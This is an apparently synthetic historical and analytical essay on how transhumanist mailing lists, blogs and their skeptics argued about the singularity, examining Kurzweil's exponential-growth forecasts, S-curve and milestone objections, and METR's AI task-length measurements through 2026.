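# How online arguments between transhumanists and skeptics in the 2000s shaped the debate about AI risk

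## The mailing lists, blogs and people involved

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. From the 1990s to about 2012, transhumanists and skeptics argued on mailing lists, forums and blogs about whether technology was accelerating towards machines smarter than people. Many transhumanists expected a "singularity", a point when machine intelligence or accelerating technology would transform human life, though they meant different things by the word. Several of them later helped to start the study of AI risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. "Skeptic" here means anyone who disputed the transhumanists' claims. Some doubted that the predicted machines were feasible, while others doubted the dates or objected to the politics.

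A mailing-list thread from October 1997 about *The Spike*, Damien Broderick's new book on the singularity, shows the tone of these arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), then eighteen, gave 2008 as the most probable date for the singularity. He estimated that between 1980 and 1995 the forecast date had moved from 2035 to 2020, a year earlier for every year that passed. On those figures, the remaining wait was 25 years in 1995 and was shrinking by two years annually, so it would reach zero in about 2008. He found the argument "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta". Hal Finney, a programmer who later received the first bitcoin payment, answered that the singularity always seemed to stay 20 to 30 years off, as AI had since the 1950s, and that chipmakers would soon reach a limit. Yudkowsky answered Finney's suspicion of 20-year forecasts with "2008? How safe is that?" His reply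 about chips began "Yawn" and listed possible substitutes, from quantum transistors to diamond disk drives.

### Transhumanists and Extropians

Both men were writing to the Extropians list, the main meeting place of a libertarian and strongly optimistic transhumanist group. Max More, an English philosopher who had changed his name from Max O'Connor, founded the group. According to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), More and a friend, T. O. Morrow, put out 50 copies of the first issue of a magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. The mailing list followed in 1991 and the first conference in 1994. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, McClellan (1995) counted only about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who read the list. The article carried the label "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult", but McClellan also wrote that he had heard scientists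 in respectable American laboratories discussing the same ideas.

The group took its name from "extropy", its word for the opposite of entropy. More defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, vitality and growth, among other things. In *The Extropian Principles* (1996) he set out five commitments: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. He wanted optimism to lead people to act, and he thought faith in a better future made them passive. He also attacked environmentalists for "irresponsible doomsday predictions", so the group's mailing list was an unlikely place for warnings about human extinction to start.

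Members disagreed about how central libertarian politics was to extropianism. When a Dutch subscriber asked in 1997 how extropianism differed from transhumanism, Nick Bostrom (1997) offered a rough definition, and the thread, *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, turned into a dispute about it. One side held that every Extropian was a transhumanist but not the reverse. A critic of that summary insisted that the Principles had never made libertarianism a defining idea. That is hard to reconcile with the 1996 text, in which More describes the free market as embodying spontaneous order and looks forward to an evolution away from democracy towards power shared among autonomous agents. Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several of the leading figures, thought the great majority were radical libertarians.

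### From the lists to the blogs

The people most important to the later debate about AI spent time on this list or argued with people who did. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, had popularized the word "singularity", mainly with a 1993 essay. Robin Hanson, an economist, contributed ideas about betting markets and the economics of copied minds. Bostrom was a philosophy student in London who later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, reached a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he used growth curves to date the singularity to 2045.

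Yudkowsky, who had no university degree, wanted to build the machine himself. He proposed a "seed AI", a fairly simple program that could rewrite its own code and so make itself steadily smarter. According to Goertzel, discussion on an e-mail list that Yudkowsky ran for "Singularitarians" led to the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first aimed to build a seed AI and later turned to preventing the harm one might do.

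Yudkowsky also started SL4, a mailing list for people already comfortable with the most extreme futurist ideas. Its members also criticized fellow futurists. A 2002 post, *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, complained that Kurzweil's belief that technology follows inevitable curves left nothing for anyone to do. Four years later Bob Seidensticker, who was skeptical of technological forecasts, asked on SL4 what Yudkowsky thought of Kurzweil. Yudkowsky (2006) called Kurzweil serious and honest but said that his book had "far, far too many details to be true". He was applying a basic rule of probability, that A and B together can never be more likely than A alone, so "someone will create AI" is always a safer forecast than "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the brain". He conceded that he had not shown any particular detail to be wrong, and that without doing so one could make the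 same objection to a physics textbook.

In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that he had discovered the research on errors of judgment only in 2003, and had then thrown out all his earlier futurism. That research became the subject of the next two venues. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, with Yudkowsky as his main co-writer, and the two argued there at length in 2008 about self-improving machines. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the core of LessWrong, a community blog where anyone could write and readers voted posts up or down. The venues had overlapping memberships. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* follows one participant, a cryptographer, from the Extropians list (1997 to 2003) to SL4 (2002 to 2008) and then to LessWrong.

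### The skeptics

The skeptics had no mailing list of their own and seldom coordinated. They wrote mostly on blogs devoted to other subjects. PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota Morris, wrote *Pharyngula*, a blog on evolution and atheism. He doubted that the transhumanists' ideas were feasible because he thought they badly underestimated the complexity of living things, especially brains. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who wrote the blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, accepted that thinking machines were possible but doubted they would arrive as soon as transhumanists expected. Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California, objected to transhumanism's politics. The motto of his blog *Amor Mundi* began *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy*, and he saw transhumanism as a way of talking about the future that served the rich.

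A second group wrote for magazines. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic*, wrote in the *Scientific American* column *In the Year 9595* (2012) that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be". Finney, who belonged to the movement, had made nearly the same observation fifteen years earlier. The science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky on video in 2008 and admitted that it went badly. In the *Scientific American* piece *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he compared Yudkowsky to the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes in the resurrection of Jesus, and described both as clever men with preposterous beliefs.

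Transhumanists and skeptics read each other's writing. In October 2006 subscribers to a mailing list about the singularity, among them Matt Mahoney (2006), discussed an article from *Skeptic* that one of them had put forward as a counter-argument. Exchanges in blog comments were less polite. In 2008 a blogger wrote that transhumanists were gripped by fear of death, and several of them objected in the comments. Goertzel saved parts of the quarrel under the heading *arguments with thoughtless anti-transhumanists* and called it a silly dialogue that he had uselessly joined.

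### Three meanings of "singularity"

Much of the argument was misdirected because the word "singularity" had no settled meaning. Hanson tried to fix this in 1998. As his page *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, received comments from 13, and then opened a two-week debate on the Extropians list with Vinge taking part. Hanson gave up after ten days, having concluded that Vinge meant little more by the word than that big changes would follow once superhuman minds existed, and that everyone else preferred to discuss their own versions of the singularity.

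Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the claims into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

He called the first "accelerating change" and named Kurzweil as an advocate. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives, but change speeds up because new technology helps produce more technology. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves (growth by a constant factor in each equal period), so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

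Vinge's idea of the singularity is the "event horizon". Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence itself, after which the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the world after the singularity is absolutely unpredictable. For example, to know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue. More's *Extropian Principles* had used the word "singularity" in roughly this sense.

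The third school is the "intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky credited to the mathematician I. J. Good and to himself. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter designers make still smarter designers. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom in a critical mass of uranium sets off more than one other. The chain would then continue until it met a physical limit, whereas with an average below one it would die out after a limited gain. The result of the explosion would be superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. People on the lists called the fastest version, lasting hours to weeks and centred on one system, a "hard takeoff" or "foom".

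Yudkowsky mainly argued that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. The event horizon school holds that no one can forecast past that arrival, and the intelligence explosion school holds that progress will outpace Moore's law as soon as machines take over the research.

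Yudkowsky was not neutral, but his distinction between the three schools is sound, and it determines what an objection can achieve. Proof that the growth of computing power will level off would invalidate Kurzweil's timetable. It would do much less to weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, which needs only one machine good enough to improve itself. Evidence that each improvement makes the next one harder would count against an intelligence explosion but not against steady exponential growth. Yudkowsky also listed a "dreaded fourth meaning", which he said newspaper readers kept reinventing, that some crazy nerds expect a huge nerd event and that it is all "geek religion". That charge is about the believers, and it could be true whichever of the three schools was right.

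### How the medium shaped the argument

No editor or referee checked posts before they appeared, so readers had to catch mistakes, as happened in the 1997 exchange. Yudkowsky had worked out his date from memory while his books were out on loan, and Finney (1997) corrected him the next morning. As far as Finney could tell, the forecast of 2035 that Yudkowsky placed in about 1980 came from *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Without an early forecast of 2035, Yudkowsky had no trend to extend. A careful journal would have caught the mistake before publication, whereas on the list it was caught only because Finney knew the book.

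The list's rules also limited who argued. Its manager, David McFadzean (1996), sent new subscribers a welcome message with a reading list and a warning that this was not "a forum for debating the basics". Anyone who defended socialised medicine or a natural death at sixty could expect to be refuted and then ignored. The same message quoted Finney, who welcomed talk of practical obstacles but thought it a waste of time to tell the list that governments were good or death desirable. So the list had room for doubts about feasibility and timing, but mostly not for moral and political ones. This probably helps to explain why political criticism such as Carrico's developed elsewhere, though some occasionally appeared on the list. In a September 2000 thread about boycotting the Extropians, Paul Hughes objected to the "dominating disdain" he saw for the poor. Michael Wiik (2000) joked in reply that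 the poor would inherit a planet full of abandoned near-singularity artifacts.

Some members wrote under invented names or through anonymous remailers, services that strip the sender's identity from an e-mail. Threads could run for weeks and resume much later. In December 1996, other subscribers warned that the singularity idea could encourage cultishness and passivity. Yudkowsky (1996) replied by asking what they had done themselves. Eight months later, he returned to the subject unprompted in a message titled *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (1997). He reported that a professor who liked his essay on the singularity had talked of retiring, and he conceded the point to Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who he believed had raised it.

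Every message carried a date, so the subscribers' forecasts are easy to check. In 1997 Dan Clemmensen, another subscriber, described himself as the most radical of the believers because he had predicted in May 1996 that a singularity would occur within a decade. In 2000 Andrew Lias called it foolish to name any date, since the event might come in 2020, in 2520 or the next day. Eugene Leitl (2000) thought that too cautious. He said he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2050, and told readers that if he proved wrong they could "drop the notice by the dewar", meaning the flask where a cryonics company would be keeping his frozen body. The forecasts need careful reading because many were half jokes, and Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat whatever he wrote up to 2001 as the work of a different person.

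### What survives of the archives

The first five years of the Extropians list are missing from its public archive. On July 25, 1996, More announced that the list was moving to a new server with a public archive. A week later, Tim Freeman (1996) explained in *History/archive of list* that the old list had been private, so nobody could forward a message without its writer's permission, and anything of value on it was "essentially lost". In 1999 Harvey Newstrom, a long-standing subscriber, added that the early days had never been archived. Yudkowsky (1999) responded in mock fury, much of it in capitals, that people still mourned the Library of Alexandria while this was going on in their own backyard.

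Accounts disagree about when the private period ended. Greg Burch (1998), a director of the Extropy Institute, wrote in August 1998 that the list had dropped its subscription fee a little over three years before, which would mean 1995. Some later accounts treat everything before 1998 as private by agreement among subscribers. The evidence is against this for messages sent after July 1996, because McFadzean's welcome message told every newcomer that posts would appear in a publicly accessible archive. The claim looks right for 1991 to 1995. Burch's date can also be right if the list became free some months before anyone began archiving it publicly.

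The surviving archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 writers between 1996 and 2003, and a successor list continues from there. The site that hosted the messages blocked search engines for years, so few people came across them by accident until Wei Dai put up a copy that search engines could index. The SL4 archive, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong are also online.

Few of the writers can have expected to be read decades later. In January 2023 Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the Extropians archive for embarrassing material, so he first published one of his own messages, a 26-year-old e-mail that contained a racial slur. In *Apology for an Old Email* he repudiated it, noted that he had apologised within a day of sending it, and wrote that it would have been best for the whole list to be "buried and forgotten". Oxford University investigated and told him that August that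 it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom remembered the list as unmoderated and very noisy, with occasional interesting ideas. Burch's 1998 rules let the institute expel anyone at any time without notice, but by then the offending message was already in the archive.

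## The argument from exponential growth

Kurzweil based his prediction of a singularity on growth curves, which gave skeptics something definite to check. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that most long-range forecasters fail to allow for accelerating change. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Getting that figure requires applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade. Continuous compounding gives about 15,000 years, which hardly weakens his point.

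That February, Kurzweil's summary of his planned book, *The Singularity Is Near*, reached the Extropians list. It opened with almost the same words as the essay. A subscriber who signed as Hal called it "a pretty good essay", and J. R. Molloy posted the whole text in case it disappeared from the internet. The book came out in 2005.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the argument from exponential growth to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on the doubling of coal output. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

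### How Kurzweil built his curve

Kurzweil measured the growth of computing by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. He chose this over the transistor count used in Moore's law, which he thought too narrow because it leaves out every other improvement in computer design. He collected figures for 49 machines, from the calculators of the 1890s to the personal computers of his own day.

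Kurzweil plotted computing power per dollar on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a scale, but his points curved upwards because the doubling time had shortened. It was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years from then until 1966, and one year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil's curve covered a century and five kinds of machine: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each kind improved quickly and then approached its limits, and engineers replaced it with the next. He accepted that integrated circuits would also reach their limits, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. He assumed that a sixth technology, probably circuits built in three dimensions, would then take over, as new technologies had four times before.

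Finally, he extended the curve to predict when computers would match the brain's computing capacity. He estimated that capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and the capacity of ten billion brains, his figure for the whole human race, around 2049. He said that hardware alone would not produce intelligence, and he expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain.

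Kurzweil was not worried that his estimate of the brain's computing power might be badly wrong, because if computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by little more than three years. He was right about that, but an error in the doubling time can move the date much further. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century data gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000. That figure has to double 23 times to match his estimate for the brain, which would happen by 2023 if it doubled every year and by 2046 if it doubled every two years.

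### Three kinds of growth

Three formulas are central to the dispute. In each, x is the quantity, t is time and x₀ is the starting value. T is the doubling time, K is an upper limit, and a, b and c are constants.

- Exponential growth: x = x₀ × 2^(t/T). The quantity doubles in every period of length T.
- Double exponential growth: x = a × b^(c^t), with b and c above 1. The exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doublings come closer and closer together.
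- S-curve, or logistic, growth: x = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T)). The quantity nearly doubles in each early period, then slows and levels off at K.

Kurzweil derived the first two from a simple model. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Each therefore grows in proportion to its own size, which makes its growth exponential. When he added spending on computers that also grows exponentially, the model gave double exponential growth. (The simplified formula he printed for this case is slightly wrong, because its exponent grows only with the square of time. The curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.)

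The model's weak point is the second assumption. If the computing needed to find each new piece of knowledge rises in proportion to how much people already know, knowledge and computing power both grow linearly. Kurzweil gave historical examples of tools that helped to build better tools, such as computer-aided design, but these cannot establish that the returns on computing stay constant.

We can see why it is so hard to tell an exponential from an S-curve by comparing a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year with S-curves that start the same way but level off at 1,000 and 10,000.

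| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 9,906 |

At year five, the three curves lie within about 3% of one another, and few measurements of technology are precise enough to tell them apart. By year ten the lower S-curve has fallen to half the exponential, and by year twenty to about a thousandth of it. So even a close fit between early data and an exponential is almost no help in predicting where growth will stop.

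### The S-curve objection

Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to business forecasting, objected in the 2000s that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, and that an apparent exponential is the early part of an S-curve. His objection carried weight because Kurzweil had used Modis's data on historical milestones.

Kurzweil had already accepted half of this in 2001. He agreed that every particular technology, including Moore's law, follows an S-curve, but held that innovation joins the S-curves into a continuing exponential. His 2005 book called this a "cascade of S-curves". He wrote that rabbits in a new habitat run out of food, whereas technology supplies its own resources because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He accepted that matter and energy ultimately limit computation but did not expect anyone to approach that limit in the twenty-first century. He had been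 even less concerned about resources in 1990, when he wrote in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* that chips "use insignificant amounts of electricity", a description that does not fit today's AI data centres.

Kurzweil's reply is a good one for computing. Finney's 1997 remark about chipmakers had seemed to imply that a limit on one kind of chip is a limit on computation, and the reply shows that this doesn't follow. But Kurzweil now has to show that a successor will be ready on time and will improve at least as fast as the technology it replaces. The four past replacements are encouraging, but they are few and all come from one industry.

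Other industries have fared worse. The speed record for a crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976, and airlines withdrew Concorde without buying anything faster. LessWrong readers who argued about Kurzweil's book also cited nuclear power, drug discovery and construction costs as examples. His defenders answered that the law applies best to information technology, and Kurzweil himself wrote that it can be measured most precisely there. This restriction is reasonable, but he had also written that the law applied to "all of technology".

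Even within computing, engineers had reasons to doubt the upward bend. In the 1990s chipmakers raced to beat their industry's official road map, and for a while performance grew faster than Moore's law alone would suggest. Chip engineers widely expected this to stop. For decades, smaller transistors had also allowed faster clocks without overheating, but that was about to end. Clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s. Kurzweil could fairly reply that he had forecast calculations per dollar, not clock speed. His reasoning was still weaker than the engineers', because he relied mainly on the shape of the curve without examining closely what produced it, as they had.

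The measure can also change during an argument. Around 2011 Kurzweil forecast that solar power would meet all the world's energy needs within 16 to 20 years. Installed capacity was doubling every two years, and he calculated that eight more doublings would be enough. Critics pointed out that he had tracked how much computing a dollar buys, but was now tracking how much solar capacity people had installed. The cost of a complete solar installation in the United States had fallen by only about half between 1998 and 2010. Installed capacity can grow exponentially for years because of subsidies and a low starting point, so it is weaker evidence about the technology itself.

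### The dispute over milestones

Kurzweil drew another chart to show that acceleration had begun long before computers. It runs from the first living things through mammals, humans, farming and the wheel to modern inventions. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

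The political blogger Kevin Drum examined this chart in *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly in 2005. He thought the machines were feasible, regarded the brain as a biological computer, and accepted that cheap hardware would match it in about 20 years. But he noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before his own time, so he extended the line to the previous month. According to the extended chart, inventions as important as the telephone or the computer should already have been arriving about once a week. Drum asked why the singularity was still 40 years off.

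Kurzweil answered by e-mail that a chart with two logarithmic axes cannot be used for extrapolation. Its time axis counts backwards from the present, so it cannot show the future. He had meant the chart only to show that change had sped up in the past. He wrote that a forecast needs a linear time axis and an analysis showing that the quantity will not reach a limit.

He was right about the geometry, and his reply answers Drum's joke. But the same geometry means that the chart doesn't support 2045 or any other date. The straight line may be weak evidence even about the past, since people remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones. Suppose a scholar in the year 1500 had listed turning points 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before his own time. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so these turning points would also lie on a straight line, and the acceleration would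 seem to culminate in 1500.

Myers attacked the biological part of the chart, where Kurzweil had plotted the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as a series of innovations. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), Myers replied that biologists could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows, which had kept pace with primates through the first few billion years of the chart. He asked whether cows were on course to the Singularity.

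To guard against the charge that he had picked his own milestones, Kurzweil had plotted fifteen lists in the book that other people had compiled, from sources including encyclopedias and a museum. All of them showed the same trend. This answers the charge of personal bias but not Myers's objection, because the compilers were all humans explaining how the modern human world came about, and they would all tend to leave out the same things, such as the cow.

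### Nordmann's grandmother

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, denied that technology was accelerating at all. In *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), he compared his own life with his grandmother's. Between the 1880s and the 1960s, she saw electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and the computer arrive, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen computing and the contraceptive pill spread, and men walk on the moon "with little to come of it".

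Readers of the magazine, *IEEE Spectrum*, replied with their own examples of inventions. One agreed with Nordmann at first, but changed his mind after listing every life-changing technology since about 1957, from pacemakers and container shipping to mobile phones. Another complained that Nordmann's illustrated timeline proved nothing, because the result depended on which inventions he had selected. Myers made the same complaint about Kurzweil. Neither side had chosen a measure before looking at the history, so each could find the trend it expected.

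Nordmann was more persuasive about what happens when forecasters apply a growth curve from one field to another. His example was brain-computer interfaces, which let a person send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought alone in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts inferred that such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. Growth of twentyfold every four years would actually give 16,000 bits a minute by 2014, which is well beyond ordinary speech. Nordmann pointed out that users had to concentrate intensely to send each bit, and the growth figures did not reflect that limit. To remove it, researchers would have to learn far more about how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

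He also explained why Moore's law was a poor model for other fields. The chip industry had adopted it as a target and spent heavily to meet it, so the law partly caused the growth it described. No comparable effort drove the curves for medicine or brain science.

One reader raised a separate objection, that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity. The reader argued that the main question is whether someone can build an AI that improves itself, which Nordmann had barely discussed. Yudkowsky had drawn the same distinction between accelerating change and an intelligence explosion the year before.

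### A failed case: life expectancy

Kurzweil's forecast about human lifespans shows several of these weaknesses. In the 2001 essay he wrote that people had gained a few days of life expectancy per year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks per year in the nineteenth. He said they were now gaining "almost a half a year every year" and would gain more than a year annually within ten years. He later explained that he meant remaining life expectancy. People who gain more than a year annually have, on average, more life ahead of them at each birthday than at the last, so the forecast implied that ageing would stop limiting lifespans by about 2011.

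The starting figure was far too high. US life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years annually, and by only about 0.1 in the groups that already lived longest. The world average was rising by about 0.3, but much of that came from poorer countries reducing early deaths. Preventing a death in infancy adds decades to one life, but it isn't evidence that anybody can live past 120.

The error in the starting figure matters even if Kurzweil was right that the gains grew exponentially. His general rule of a doubling per decade turns an annual gain of half a year into a full year by 2011, but starting from 0.2 years, it takes about 23 years. The rule also did not fit the data. Since 1950, life expectancy had risen roughly in a straight line and then more slowly. A graph of the official figures up to 2001 would have shown this, but Kurzweil gave three rough numbers instead.

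By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, so his forecast had slipped by 18 years in 15 years. In 1997, Yudkowsky thought he had found the opposite trend, with predicted dates for the singularity getting closer.

### METR's measure of task length

The growth curves people argue about today track the abilities of AI systems directly, whereas Kurzweil tracked hardware and inferred the abilities from it. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

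To find a model's 50% time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half. Models usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

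METR published the first curve in March 2025, covering models released since 2019. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, and the pace then quickened. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold per year, compared with less than fourfold under METR's long-run estimate from January 2026, a doubling every 196 days.

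Some dated forecasts on this measure have been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A horizon of one working week in November would be at the upper edge of that range. Cotra had started from the long-run exponential and adjusted it upwards, but in March she admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked "much too conservative", because Claude Opus 4.6 had come out at about 12 hours.

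### What the new curve can bear

That 12-hour reading had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models, and from May 2026 it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit, though it judged the advance to be roughly on trend. For several months, then, the curve was steepest where the measurements were least reliable. The November tasks were meant to fix this, but long tasks are expensive to time. In the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the other durations were estimates.

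Independent checks suggest that METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to a different set of machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's figure.

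This pattern arises because, if every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the slope on a logarithmic scale stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can bend the line. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would be such an error, and the available data cannot rule this out.

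A bigger problem is that METR chooses self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and ordinary jobs contain few of those. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, gives figures on how the company's own researchers use AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them, and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. If agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, their horizon for this work is perhaps a twentieth to a tenth of the working week they reach on METR's tests.

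Ramez Naam, a technology writer, emphasized this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using the stricter standard of 80% success, he compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from general test scores. The projected horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

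Naam's comparison weakens the case for reading METR's curve as a forecast of when AI will do whole jobs. It counts less against METR itself, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. METR had also warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that its human times come from people new to the project. An employee who knows the code may need far less time for the same job, so an hour of inside work isn't equivalent to an hour on METR's scale. Naam lists other objections to his comparison, including that some of the tasks employees delegate may be impossible. None of these objections clearly accounts for a hundredfold gap, and the slower growth in the internal data would matter more than the gap if it continues.

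Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to avoid depending on one set of tasks. METR used the index in a study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

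A point on the index also has no fixed value in hours or dollars, so faster growth in the score does not necessarily mean equally faster growth in usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Old objections to new curves

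The complaints about milestones mostly do not apply to these measures. Kurzweil chose events after they had happened, and nothing that happened later could contradict his chart. METR defined its measure in 2025 and has since applied it to dozens of models that did not exist at the time, any of which could have fallen below the line. METR also publishes its data, which allowed an outsider to redo the analysis, and its chart does not stop 30 years early.

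METR still has some freedom in choosing tasks, because it has to replace old ones as models outgrow them. When it enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, the new mix shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, but barely changed the long-run figure. A milder version of Myers's objection also applies here because the testers, although they haven't picked milestones with hindsight, have picked the kinds of work that are easiest to mark.

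Nordmann's objection to applying one field's growth curve to another has held up better. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Progress in coding and mathematics may therefore not carry over to work that depends on judgment. METR's November update included some work of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models' judgment seems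 to be improving too, though nobody has yet measured the rate reliably. Earlier work by METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the absolute levels differed greatly.

The S-curve objection remains unresolved. METR explains that it does not fit an S-curve because the data show no slowdown, and because tiny differences in data from the early part of such a curve produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In the table above, ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 give almost the same value at year five. The absence of a slowdown is therefore evidence against a nearby ceiling, but hardly any evidence about a ceiling several doublings further on.

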